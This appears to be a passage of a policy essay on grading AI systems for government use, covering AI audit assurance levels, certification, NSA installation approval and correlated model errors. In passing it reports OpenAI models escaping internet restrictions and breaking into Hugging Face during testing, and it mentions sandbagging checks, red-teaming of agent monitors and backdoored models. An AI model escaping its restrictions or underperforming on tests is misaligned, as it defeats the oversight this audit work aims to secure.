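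Other governments do not appear to be further along. The European Union's AI Act sorts AI systems by how risky their use is and requires high-risk systems to meet a set of standards, but it does not give higher marks to systems with stronger protection. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) reviewed the public arrangements of 24 countries, leaving out military uses. Most had set up institutions to deal with AI but were weaker at technical evaluation and verifying compliance, the skills a graded scheme needs most.

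## The case for graded audits by independent evaluators

Private auditors, rather than the state, could examine AI developers and grade each audit by how much confidence it justifies. Brundage, an AI policy researcher who used to work at OpenAI, announced a detailed plan for this in *The Launch of AVERI* in January 2026. AVERI, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, is a think tank he co-founded to make such audits effective and universal. He and coauthors at dozens of organizations propose four AI Assurance Levels, AAL-1 to AAL-4.

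These levels grade assurance, whereas RAND's SL1 to SL5 grade the strength of a developer's defences against theft. If a developer says it has reached SL3, a three-week audit could give the claim only weak support. A three-year audit would have a higher assurance level, even if it showed with great confidence that the claim was false.

Brundage and his coauthors want private auditors to do most of the auditing because governments struggle to hire enough skilled people and to keep pace with new models. They also think it unwise to concentrate power over AI in one institution. Governments would set minimum requirements for auditors, accredit them and punish negligent ones, much as in financial auditing. The case for private auditors is weakest where the threat is a foreign state. Brundage and his coauthors accept that AAL-4 would probably need government involvement, partly for access to national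 security information.

### Why auditors would examine the whole company

Auditors can be right about everything they looked at and still mislead the people who rely on them when one part of a company, or a simplified picture of it, is treated as if it showed the overall risk. Brundage and his coauthors call this an abstraction error and describe four ways it can happen.

The auditors may pick the wrong system, because a developer runs many models at once, including research versions, internal tools with wide permissions and versions built for particular customers. If a government department receives a model with different safeguards from the public one, as might happen, it would learn little from a good report on the public product.

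The system may also change after the audit. The company can connect a new tool or relax a filter without changing the model's weights.

A system can be unsafe even when each of its parts is safe. A model that refuses a harmful request in one conversation may carry it out in pieces across several, or when it runs inside software that lets it take many steps on its own. Conversely, strong controls can make a worrying model fairly safe to use.

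Finally, the auditors may check the wrong systems. A company can carefully guard the service it offers customers but leave its research servers exposed. Someone who steals the model's weights from those servers can run the model without the safeguards the auditors checked.

During internal testing in 2026, OpenAI models bypassed their restrictions on internet access and broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Apollo Research, a lab that evaluates AI models, points out in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that testing the final model before release could not have caught this, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Apollo adds that many risks depend as much on a company's procedures as on the model.

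Brundage and his coauthors want auditors to examine a company's models and systems, its computing hardware and its governance together. Hardware matters because a company might have used unaccounted-for computing power to train a model it hasn't disclosed. Governance matters partly because auditors read documents that employees wrote and need to know what pressures those employees were under.

The plan's audits cover the whole of a company that keeps its model weights private, but not the customers who build on its models. An auditor would not check, for example, whether a benefits office using a model keeps one claimant's data out of another's summary. The plan leaves such checks to separate assessments of particular uses.

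### The four assurance levels

Suppose a developer says it is running no copy of its model with the safety filters off. At AAL-1, auditors would mostly take its word. At AAL-2, they would interview staff and check a sample of systems. At AAL-3, they would watch all the company's deployments and compare them with its records of computing use. At AAL-4, they would also check that nobody had falsified the records.

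| Level | Duration | Rough cost | Readiness expected in January 2026 | What auditors still take on trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months | $300,000 to $600,000 | Already feasible | Most of what the company tells them |
| AAL-2 | Months at least | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 | That their samples are typical and the company is not deceiving them |
| AAL-3 | Several years | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent |
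| AAL-4 | Continuous | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 | That nobody has a wholly new way to cheat |

The coauthors attach very high uncertainty to the costs. The 2027 dates assumed that large investments would begin soon.

**AAL-1** gives limited assurance about one system. Auditors use several versions of the model through its API, the interface that customers' software uses. They can read the model's intermediate reasoning and switch off the filters that block some inputs and outputs. The company supplies an organization chart, a few internal documents and formal statements about how it trained the model. The auditors also interview key staff and run their own tests for dangerous abilities, such as hacking, along with some attacks.

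These auditors can find dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal, basic failures in safeguards, and obvious conflicts between the company's policies and its paperwork. They will probably miss abilities that take skill to draw out, differences between the paperwork and what the company does, undisclosed models, and any deliberate concealment. In the paper's example, auditors report after three weeks that they "found no evidence that the system can reliably assist with novel cyberattacks". The reliability of such a conclusion depends on how thoroughly they searched, and it soon goes out of date.

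**AAL-2** gives moderate assurance, based mainly on evidence the auditors gather themselves. They have "gray-box" access, which lets them see some of what happens inside the model. They read samples of the training logs, past decisions about releases, and the company's safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a system is safe enough. They also interview staff across the safety, security, policy and product teams. They repeat some of the company's own tests, investigate whether the model deliberately does badly on tests, and check that the model customers use is the one they audited.

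Such an audit should expose negligence, weak basic security and cherry-picked test results. In the example conclusion, the auditors "independently reproduced the company's internal capability evaluations" and confirmed that the company had followed its release procedure. They could still miss secret training runs, sophisticated fraud and problems in areas they did not sample.

**AAL-3** gives high assurance. The lead auditor stays for years, brings in specialists and may examine any system or decision. The auditors have full access to the internals of every model ("white-box" access) and to the training data. Software monitors for changes in the models' behaviour and for undisclosed training, and the auditors review major decisions as the company makes them. They could report "continuous visibility into all major training runs and deployments" and rule out hidden training runs above an agreed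 size.

Most concealment would fail at AAL-3. But several people working together might corrupt the monitoring system, or someone might have tampered with the hardware before it arrived. According to the paper, a very sceptical party would still not rely on AAL-3 when the stakes were very high.

**AAL-4** gives very high assurance, by a standard taken from arms control. The auditors assume that the company has the money and motive to cheat. Several independently chosen teams make unannounced inspections, take sample hardware apart to look for tampering, and use logs that nobody can secretly alter. Whistleblowers can earn rewards for reporting hidden computing power, and other testers attack the verification equipment. The auditors could then conclude that a company had kept to agreed limits on training for dangerous abilities, "even accounting for potential evasion attempts".

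The envisioned agreement is between the United States and China, and neither side would take the other's word. Even under such an agreement, auditors might miss a method of evasion nobody had thought of, or an unknown flaw in a well-studied cryptographic algorithm. The NSA's Type 1 evaluators had similar worries about tampering and supply chains, but they were examining a telephone, which is much smaller than an AI company and doesn't keep changing.

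### Progress since January 2026

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, reviewed an Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by Anthropic's models. Brundage and his coauthors counted this review among the first AAL-1 audits, and they hoped AAL-2 would be ready by mid-2026. That date has passed, and no audit labeled AAL-2 seems to have appeared.

Outsiders have nevertheless had more access to the companies than before. In March, one METR employee spent three weeks trying to defeat some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities, according to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026). In July and August, METR and Redwood Research, another safety organization, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face break-in. They could not question the model involved or look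 directly at the relevant infrastructure data. There was so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

Neither visit fits a single level. In some respects the evaluators had better access than AAL-1 requires, but the work took no longer than an AAL-1 audit and covered a small part of each company. The AALs combine duration, access, methods and breadth in one number, but in practice these have not risen together. A single grade for either visit would have hidden how deep the evaluators went or how little they covered.

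A longer arrangement began in October, when Anthropic started giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic promises that METR will publish its risk assessments. Brundage and his coauthors had suggested placing auditors inside companies as a simple way to get the continuous monitoring that AAL-3 needs, so this may be the closest thing yet to a step towards it.

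The change is very recent. Five days after the announcement, METR published Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, which it had agreed to under older terms. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's report and describe their review as "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it redacted nothing.

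Some demand for independent audits now comes from legislation. Charnock and colleagues note that Illinois requires large frontier developers to hire a third party every year to audit their compliance with its new safety law. The law also requires developers to publish a safety framework, so the auditors will partly be checking companies against rules the companies wrote.

### What this means for a top tier

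Brundage and his coauthors recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier AI, which they define as systems no more than a year behind the best. They want AAL-2 soon for the leading developers. AAL-1 is feasible now, costs relatively little and is better than a company's word alone. A higher level is justified where a mistaken audit would do more damage, or where a company has strong reasons to cut corners. In January 2026 they considered AAL-3 very difficult at best and AAL-4 infeasible.

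Completeness is probably a bigger obstacle than cost. Auditors at the higher levels have to show that nobody has left anything important out, which is hard when an employee can carry a model's weights out of the building on a USB stick. Rewards for whistleblowers might help, as might compute accounting, which means tracking what a company's chips do closely enough to leave little room for a secret model. The cost, several million dollars a year, is small compared with the tens of billions in Nevo's plan for SL5 data centres.

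Another difficulty is that auditors often most need to see the records a company most needs to protect. Cryptographers can sometimes prove a fact about private data without revealing the data, but these proofs are still too slow for the largest models. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried a system that lets an evaluator test a model without either side revealing its secrets, but only with small models that were not in commercial use.

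If the Pentagon required AAL-4 for classified work now, no AI system would qualify. Officials would have to go without AI or sign waivers, and routine waivers would soon make the grade meaningless. If the Pentagon required only AAL-1, it would be taking the developer's word in the cases where a foreign state has the most reason to place an agent inside the company.

A workable top tier would have to start lower. It could require AAL-2 of the developer and a plain statement of what the auditors had not ruled out, then move to AAL-3 once auditors had shown they could do it. The department could also take less on trust by running the model on an isolated network. A model that sorts reports there cannot send them to its developer, so the auditors have one less risk to check, although they would still have to look for a backdoor. Brundage and his coauthors want governments to write audit requirements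 into their purchasing, with the strongest requirements for fields such as health and defence.

### Certification as a market signal

Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues (2026) begin the Digital Trust Council's case for certification, *Closing the AI Trust Gap*, by arguing that AI has become what the economist George Akerlof called a "market for lemons". A lemon is a bad used car that buyers can't tell from a good one.

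Suppose a careful vendor's system is worth $150,000 to a hospital and costs $130,000 to supply, while a careless vendor's is worth $90,000 and costs $70,000. If the hospital can't tell them apart and thinks each equally likely, it will pay at most the average, $120,000. The careful vendor would lose money at that price, so it leaves the market. The hospital realizes that only the careless vendor is left and offers no more than $90,000. If the hospital trusted a certificate, it could pay the careful vendor $140,000 and both would be better off.

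Papakonstantinou and colleagues argue that publishing more information would not solve the problem. Companies have reason to keep quiet about their systems' weaknesses, because disclosing them helps regulators, rivals and people who want to sue. Buyers also have no way to check the disclosures. Investors are in a similar position. In a 2026 survey of 56 venture-capital practitioners that the Council cites, 73% thought companies with stronger responsible-AI practices were likelier to succeed financially, but only 14% rated their own ability to assess risk as good. The survey is small, but its results are consistent with the theory.

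More unusually, the Council demands evidence that a system does some good. Its researchers compared ten existing schemes, including the EU's AI Act and NIST's risk framework, and found that none required such evidence. A company could meet the main standards and still sell a product that helped nobody. The researchers propose tiers, with stronger evidence of good outcomes required to reach the higher ones. For the benefits office, that might mean showing that claimants get correct decisions sooner.

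This differs from both the AALs and the NSA's types. Brundage's auditors would check claims about safety and security, and the NSA's endorsements covered only security. Evidence of benefit is useful to a buyer, but it shouldn't raise a security grade. The Council admires LEED, a rating system for green buildings, partly because a building can earn a certificate without doing well on every criterion, so low water use can make up for poor materials. But good results for claimants can't make up for a security flaw that exposes their files. Partial credit therefore makes sense only above a fixed minimum for safety, which the Council also wants.

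Outcomes are harder to assess than paperwork, but outsiders can assess them on a small scale. Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, tried a method on a large firm's tool for tagging documents and a public agency's tool for allocating housing. They interviewed the people involved at each stage and examined data, models and results. They found problems specific to each system, and six experts gave the method broadly favourable reviews. But the study did not test whether better procedures lead to better outcomes, and any scheme that grades procedures depends on this being true.

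A certificate also achieves nothing if buyers choose on price and convenience, as Papakonstantinou and colleagues acknowledge. They propose writing certification into purchasing rules, insurance and investors' checks. They cite SOC 2, a voluntary standard for protecting customers' data, which spread because large businesses began to insist on it. Connecticut has taken a different approach, with a pilot programme for independent organizations that check whether AI systems meet the state's goals.

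### Box-ticking and misread grades

Once a grade is worth money, companies will aim for the grade itself. Auditors may help, particularly if the companies choose and pay them. Enron had auditors, and Boeing did much of its own certification of the 737 MAX. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* warns that a badly built assessment system could protect AI companies more than it protects people.

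Brundage and his coauthors would keep the goals of an audit fixed but let the methods change with the technology, and they would leave auditors free to choose their own tests and investigate unexpected findings. A separate body would inspect the auditors and could withdraw their accreditation, as the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board can in American financial auditing. Brundage also worries about auditors "churning out zillions of low-grade audits" if the law requires more audits than good auditors can do.

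This is a reasonable answer, but it relies on standards that auditors do not yet have. Brundage calls the first standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, which AVERI helped write, an early "bronze standard". In September 2026 the journalist Jacek Krywko reported in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that no standard existed for a rigorous audit. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, told him that a million documents are as useless to an auditor as none, and that auditors mainly need access to people. A company could therefore meet a long list of access requirements and still learn nothing unwelcome from the audit. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) adds that even evaluators inside a company may achieve little if their findings have little influence on its decisions.

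The other danger is that people will mistake a high audit grade for a safety grade. Financial auditors have faced a similar misunderstanding for decades, since much of the public believes an audit guarantees that there is no fraud. The numbering of the AALs encourages the same mistake. A developer could truthfully advertise an AAL-3 audit in which the auditors concluded, with high confidence, that its safeguards were poor. The coauthors expect most published conclusions to be favourable, because companies can fix problems before the report comes out. Readers will then get used to treating a high level as a favourable conclusion.

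Their remedy is a standard public summary that lists the audit's scope, assurance level and conclusions separately, while the full report also explains what the auditors left out and any reservations they had. That would work for a purchasing officer who reads it, but less well for the Council's aim of a signal simple enough for a busy market, because a simpler signal leaves out more of these details. A two-part grade such as "SL3, confirmed at AAL-2" might keep the most important one. It shows both how strong the protection against theft is and how thoroughly anyone has checked it, and it is short enough to print on a contract.

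## The case for approving each installation instead of ranking products

A grade such as "SL3, confirmed at AAL-2" describes a developer, but not the network on which a department will run the model, the files the model can open or the people who will read its answers. A rival view is that officials should approve installations instead of ranking products. An installation is a specific set of products, together with their settings, their connections and the people who run them. The best evidence for this view is that the NSA, which ran the Type 1 to Type 4 ranking, now steers its customers first towards layered arrangements of ordinary commercial products.

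### How military and commercial encryption converged

During the Cold War, military electronics were different from consumer electronics and usually better. *The Myth of Consumer-Grade Security*, a 2019 essay by the cryptographer Bruce Schneier on his blog Schneier on Security, describes how the gap closed. In the 1980s, innovation started to shift to consumer electronics, and the armed forces began buying commercial equipment. Encryption took longer because until the mid-1990s American law treated it as a munition and allowed companies to export only products with keys short enough to break easily. Internet commerce changed that, since online shops need much the same protection as armies.

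The NSA also changed its choice of algorithms. In 2005 it announced Suite B, which included the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES) for encrypting data. AES is the public algorithm that replaced DES, and banks, websites and phones also use it. Secret information required a key of at least 128 bits, and top secret information required 256. In 2015 the NSA replaced Suite B with a similar set, the Commercial National Security Algorithm Suite, and asked departments to use the top secret key lengths for all classified information.

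The devices still differed. A commercial product that runs AES with a 256-bit key in a federally validated module is good enough for sensitive unclassified government data but not, by itself, for classified data. Schneier is right about the mathematics, but he slightly overstates the case when he writes that consumer-grade encryption is the same as military-grade encryption. He notes himself that the classified networks add physical controls to the commercial hardware and software they use.

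The NSA needed a way to protect secrets with commercial products that were good but less closely examined than Type 1 devices, so it decided to use two of them at once.

### How Commercial Solutions for Classified works

Commercial Solutions for Classified (CSfC) is the NSA's programme for protecting classified data with layers of commercial products. The NSA approves the products but does not rank them. A manufacturer has an independent laboratory test its product against published requirements for that kind of device, then signs an agreement with the NSA. The NSA then adds the product to a list of approved components. It updates the list every two or three weeks and moves products it no longer approves to an archive.

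To send secrets through a listed product, a customer has to use it in one of the NSA's published reference designs, called capability packages. The four packages cover mobile devices, wireless networks within a site, connections between sites, and stored data. Each explains how the components fit together and how to configure them, without naming brands. The NSA reviews each package twice a year.

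Suppose an official wants to read classified files on a laptop in a hotel. The laptop encrypts her traffic with one product, then again with a second, before sending it over the hotel's network. At her department, one gateway removes the outer layer of encryption and another removes the inner one. An eavesdropper who has found a flaw in the outer product still has only an encrypted message. The two products normally come from different manufacturers, which makes it less likely that both have the same flaw.

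The department also has to register the installation with the NSA. It submits network diagrams, test results and a checklist comparing what it built with the reference design. Its own authorizing official signs to confirm the checklist is accurate. If the NSA is satisfied, it registers the installation for a year. The department can hire a specialist company from a list the NSA has vetted, but the specialist cannot approve the result.

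Published NSA guidance divides responsibility for risk between two officials. The Deputy National Manager for National Security Systems accepts the risk in the published design. The local authorizing official must make sure the actual installation matches that design and continues to match it. The local official also decides questions that depend on location and mission, such as when the department should treat a missing laptop as lost.

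NSA policy is that customers should consider CSfC first. The agency says the programme "has not replaced Type 1", a retired label that it still uses. It also continues to support purpose-built government equipment for customers who already have it or whose needs nothing else can meet.

This is strong evidence for the installation view, since the NSA had good reason to be cautious about secrets. But it also had practical motives, because its customers wanted current technology quickly and it expected competition to save money. The agency describes the protection as "adequate", which is more modest than the "most stringent" in the old Type 1 definition. It also still requires components to be tested, so the arrangement depends partly on evaluating products.

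### What a second layer is worth

If each layer of encryption fails once in 100 cases and the failures are independent, both layers fail together in 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001 of cases, or once in 10,000. Two fairly ordinary products used together can therefore be as reliable as a single product that fails 100 times less often than either of them.

Now suppose that a tenth of each layer's failures come from a cause that defeats both layers. This shared cause occurs in 0.001 of cases. Each layer also fails separately in 0.009 of cases, so separate failures coincide in 0.009 × 0.009 = 0.000081 of cases. The installation therefore fails in 0.001081 of cases, or about once in 925. That is almost eleven times the rate in the first calculation, and the shared cause accounts for more than nine-tenths of the failures.

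Adding a third layer hardly helps. If the shared cause defeats all three, they fail together about once in 999 cases, compared with once in a million if their failures were fully independent. With two layers, halving each layer's separate failures only reduces joint failures to about once in 980 cases. If each layer still fails once in 100 cases but only a twentieth of those failures share a cause, both fail together about once in 1,690 cases. An engineer with a limited budget should therefore look for shared causes first.

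The two layers of encryption on the hotel laptop could fail together in several ways. Both start on the laptop, so malicious software there could read the files before either product encrypts them. Both products use AES, so a mathematical break in AES would defeat both. Somebody might also tamper with both products in the same warehouse. The calculation also assumes that failures are random, but a spy looks for the one weakness that defeats both layers, so once in 925 may be too optimistic against a capable state.

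The NSA now lets one company supply both layers if it can show that the two products are independent enough. The company must document differences in their software, cryptographic libraries, hardware and development teams, and the code must be significantly different. It must also show that the supply chain is no riskier than it would be with two vendors. This rule makes sense because it addresses the likely causes of a shared failure, and whether the products come from different manufacturers is only a rough guide to those.

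### Commercial models on classified networks

The Pentagon already approves part of the installation in which an AI model runs. It hosts much of its software on commercial cloud services, which it sorts by Impact Level according to how sensitive the data is and how much harm would result from losing it or being unable to rely on it. The Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA), which sets the requirements, uses four levels. It originally had six, but officials merged Levels 1 and 3 into the levels above them, according to *Cloud Computing Security Requirements Guide*, a DISA briefing (Rice 2018).

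| Impact Level | Information | Main hosting requirements |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Public information and other unclassified data without special controls | A cloud service that public customers may share, reached over the internet |
| 4 | Controlled unclassified information | A connection through a Pentagon access point, with strong software separation between customers |
| 5 | More sensitive controlled information, including unclassified national security systems | Hardware physically separate from that of non-federal customers |
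| 6 | Classified information up to secret | Cleared facilities, a standalone or secret network, and provider staff with secret clearances |

DISA's *Cloud Computing Mission Owner Security Requirements Guide* (2025) does not cover missions classified above secret. But officials do talk about Impact Level 7, which Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026) calls "a semi-official term for the most highly classified systems".

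A department needs two approvals to use a cloud service. DISA's provisional authorization covers a particular service, not the company that sells it. An authorizing official in the department must then issue a separate authorization to operate for each application or use. CSfC divides risk similarly.

On 1 May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle to deploy their AI on its Level 6 and Level 7 networks. A spokesperson told Breaking Defense that some of the companies were already under contract and others were still settling the details. It was not clear how the military would use the tools, according to Federal News Network's *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI* (2026).

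At the end of August, ChatGPT and Grok joined Google's Gemini on GenAI.mil, the military's AI portal for unclassified work. Vincent (2026) reports in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* that all three had cleared Level 5. ChatGPT was approved after months of security testing, Tucker (2026) reports in *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today*. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, told reporters he estimated that by September about 90% of the classified work that had relied on Anthropic's models had moved to other vendors, following the company's dispute with the Pentagon (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*).

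Suppose the intelligence unit in the earlier illustration sorts secret reports with a model on a Level 6 service. The authorization gives the unit good reason to think that the servers are in a cleared facility, outsiders cannot reach them over the internet, and the provider's staff have clearances. It does not show whether the model can recognize an urgent report, would obey an instruction hidden in a captured document, or would invent a detail when asked for a summary. An excellent model and a poor one would have the same level if they ran on the same servers.

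The second approval could cover the model's behaviour, because the authorizing official decides whether the whole application is acceptable. But DISA wrote its requirements for cloud software in general, and they mostly concern matters such as access, encryption, network connections and incident response. An official who wanted to know how often the model misjudged a report would have to request a separate test. The Pentagon may well have run such tests on the models it admitted, but the results are not part of an Impact Level.

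### Whether models from different developers fail independently

A department could try to make up for an unreliable model by adding a second one and letting the system act only when both agree. The Pentagon now has several developers' models to choose from, but it collected them for "diversity of supply", as Michael told CNBC. He later told reporters that depending on a single model had been a mistake, since its developer might fall behind. A spare model is useful if a vendor leaves, but it protects against the first model's errors only when it checks the same work, and how much it helps depends on whether the two make different mistakes.

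The most direct recent evidence comes from *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026), which tested how well models pick the better of two answers. On 400 pairs, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91% to 93% of the time. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means the models always err together. They made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as independent models would have.

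A standard formula converts this into an effective number of judges. If *n* judges have an average error correlation of *ρ*, together they provide about as much evidence as *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*) independent judges. For these three models the result is 3 / 2.12, or about 1.4, so adding the second and third judges provides less evidence than adding half of an independent judge.

Using models from different developers did not make their errors less correlated. Among six frontier models, the average correlation was 0.42 for pairs from different developers and 0.40 for pairs of Google's Gemini models. The researchers checked whether the frontier models were just getting the hardest questions wrong, using smaller models' errors to measure difficulty, and the correlation on this test barely changed. They do not know the cause.

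If each layer fails with probability *p* and their failures have correlation *ρ*, both fail with probability *p*² + *ρp*(1 − *p*). The table applies this formula to the correlations above, again assuming that each layer fails once in 100 cases. None of the models was that accurate, and a correlation can change with the task and the error rate, so the figures show only how quickly the benefit of a second layer shrinks as the correlation rises.

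| Pair of layers | Error correlation | Both fail about once in |
|---|---|---|
| Fully independent layers | 0 | 10,000 |
| A frontier model and a small open-weight model | 0.07 | 1,260 |
| Layers with a tenth of their failures in common | 0.1 | 925 |
| Frontier models from different developers | 0.42 | 235 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, taken in pairs | 0.56 | 177 |

A small open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download) looks like the best partner for a frontier model, except that the small models in the study were right only about two-thirds of the time. A checker that is wrong on a third of documents would raise so many false alarms that staff might start to ignore it.

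Other tasks mostly give similar results. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) covers more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had guessed. Models from the same company shared more errors, as did more accurate models, even those with different developers and designs. This is a problem for sensitive work, because a department would want two of the most accurate models available, and those tend to share more errors.

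Comparing models in pairs can understate how often they all fail together. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gave mathematics problems to 67 models from 21 providers and found that all 67 failed on the same 5.2% of problems, about two and a half times the share predicted from correlations between pairs. The result rests on only 17 problems, and faulty answer keys could explain some of those. Still, no method of choosing among the models' answers can produce a correct answer that none of them gave.

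Voting can be less accurate than using the best single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. The models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. Requiring both models to approve is safer than a vote because one model's error is then not enough to cause harm, but it doesn't protect against an error that both models make.

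Some evidence points the other way. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) reports a correlation of only 0.12 between Claude and Gemini across 62 tasks, although correlations within another group of models averaged 0.90. But when models forecast events for *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of Claude and Gemini had a correlation of 0.74, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 typically for human forecasters. The two studies measured different things, so both results may be right. A department would have to test its own pair of models on its own work.

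*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) reports that developers train on much of the same public text, sometimes build on the same base models, and test against the same benchmarks, so different models are likely to share some errors. In one experiment the paper cites, a majority vote among three versions of AI-written software still cut the average number of failures from about 387 to 131. In another, combining models gave less than half the improvement expected if their errors were independent. A second model is therefore often worth having, but a department should not estimate the pair's failure rate by multiplying the two individual rates.

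The NSA can ask a manufacturer to show that two encryption products have different code, but two AI developers would find it much harder to show that their models learned different things from largely the same internet. A better second layer may be something other than a language model, like the program that checks markings against clearances in the report-sorting illustration. That program shares no training data with the model, but it can only enforce rules that somebody can write down.

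### When nobody has examined the model closely

The main objection to approving installations is that each one inherits the faults of the products inside it. DISA accepts this for cloud services, where an application inherits the provider's remaining risk along with its protections. For AI models the inherited risk could be large. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a policy research group, told DefenseScoop that AI companies and even adversaries can always tamper with a model to make it "output a specific view". Her example was Grok, whose own developers had changed its standing instructions to nudge its answers, a kind of tampering that guards and an isolated network would not prevent.

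CSfC doesn't answer this objection, because a laboratory tests every component before the local official sees it. For an AI model, the Impact Levels cover where it runs and the authorization to operate covers its use, but neither requires a laboratory to examine the model itself.

Supporters of approving each installation can reply that even a close examination might miss a well-hidden fault in a large model, so it is wiser to build an installation that limits the damage. The Pentagon did something like this with Claude. Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official now at Georgetown University, told Scientific American that Claude ran on top of existing software and appeared only in certain tightly controlled places. She compared it to a chatbot rather than an agent free to roam. If the report-sorting model can only suggest a destination and has no connection to the outside world, a backdoor in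 it cannot send secrets abroad.

This reply works well when the harm has to cross a boundary that the installation controls, as stolen data does, but it is much weaker when the model's answer itself does the harm. Suppose someone has tampered with the model so that it rates reports about one country's navy as routine. Every report still goes to an analyst with the right clearance, and the access records are in order, but the analysts read the warnings too late. A second frontier model might catch the error, unless it misjudges the same reports.

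To catch this, somebody has to test the model on reports whose correct priority is already known, and the test is more useful if every department can rely on it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking* proposes a standard set of tasks and measures for comparing the models the military uses. These would be similar to the laboratory tests in CSfC, though better at finding ordinary weaknesses than deliberate tampering.

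The installation view is therefore strongest when it includes an examination of the model. The examiners needn't place every model on a single scale. They could list a model as suitable for sorting documents without implying that it suits planning supply routes. A reference design for document sorting could then specify which files the model may read, require the program that checks markings, and forbid outside connections. The local official would check that the real office matched the design, which is easier than judging a language model from scratch. Someone more senior, like the Deputy National Manager in CSfC, would have to accept the risk in the design itself.

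## The case against relying on grades

Officials may approve a product, a company or an installation, but in each case someone has to examine it, and busy buyers will read the grade rather than the report. Sceptics extend the worries about AI audits to all grades. They argue that vendors choose and pay the examiner and steer the examination towards the parts that will pass, and that buyers mistake a narrow finding for a general promise of safety. Evaluators have graded computer security products since the 1980s, so these complaints can be checked against a long record.

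### Three ladders

The US Department of Defense's Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria, usually called the Orange Book, graded computer systems by how well they could protect classified information. The NSA evaluated the systems. Each class included the requirements of the class below it.

| Class | What it added |
|---|---|
| D | Nothing: the system had failed to reach a higher class |
| C1 | Logins, and control by users over who opens their files |
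| C2 | A record of each person's actions, and the wiping of storage before reuse |
| B1 | Labels such as "secret" on files, with rules that users cannot override |
| B2 | A mathematical model of the security rules, and a search for hidden ways to leak data |
| B3 | A security core small and simple enough to analyse and test thoroughly |
| A1 | No new functions, but a formal specification of the design and mathematical checks of it against the rules |

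From C1 to B3, each higher class required a system to do more and its makers to supply better evidence. A1 required the same functions as B3, with better evidence. No class combined the simple controls of C2 with the proofs of A1 for buyers who wanted both.

Few vendors attempted the top class, A1. Honeywell's SCOMP, a communications processor, reached it in the mid-1980s, and only a handful of products followed. Digital Equipment Corporation spent years building an A1 system and cancelled it in 1990, before it went on sale. Steven Lipner, who led that project, wrote in *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book* (2015) that the criteria's emphasis on high assurance and on rules that users cannot override made evaluation slow and costly for commercial vendors. The lower classes were easier to reach but could mislead. At a National Academies workshop in 2004, a panelist said of systems approved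 at C2 that "people thought that it meant something, but it didn't".

The Common Criteria, an international standard, replaced the Orange Book and its European counterparts. Vendors had complained of paying for the same evaluation on both sides of the Atlantic, and in October 1998 five countries agreed to recognize each other's results, as Robinson (2000) reports in *Security Product Trust Demands Laboratory Test and Evaluation*. Under the standard, a document called the Security Target describes a product's security functions, and a separate evaluation assurance level, from EAL1 to EAL7, sets how closely the product is examined.

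| Level | What the evaluators add |
|---|---|
| EAL1 | Tests of the product's functions against its documentation |
| EAL2 | The basic design, the developer's own test results and an independent search for weaknesses |
| EAL3 | How completely the developer tested, and how it controlled the development work |
| EAL4 | The detailed design and some of the source code |
| EAL5 | A design written in a restricted notation with fixed meanings, and stronger simulated attackers |
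| EAL6 | A more rigorously structured design, and highly capable attackers |
| EAL7 | A mathematical specification and verification of the design |

A plus sign, as in EAL5+, means the product also meets some requirement beyond its level. The EALs mostly grade assurance, like the AALs proposed for audits of AI developers.

FIPS 140 is the US government's standard for cryptographic modules, the chips, cards and programs that hold keys and encrypt data. Its four levels differ most in physical protection. Level 1 requires approved algorithms but no physical protection beyond production-quality parts. Level 2 adds seals or coatings that show whether someone has opened the module, and limits access according to the operator's role. Level 3 adds a strong case, circuits that erase the keys when someone opens it, and a check on each operator's identity. Level 4 requires the module to detect an attack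 on its casing from any direction and erase its keys, and to withstand abnormal voltages and temperatures.

### Why the United States gave up assurance levels

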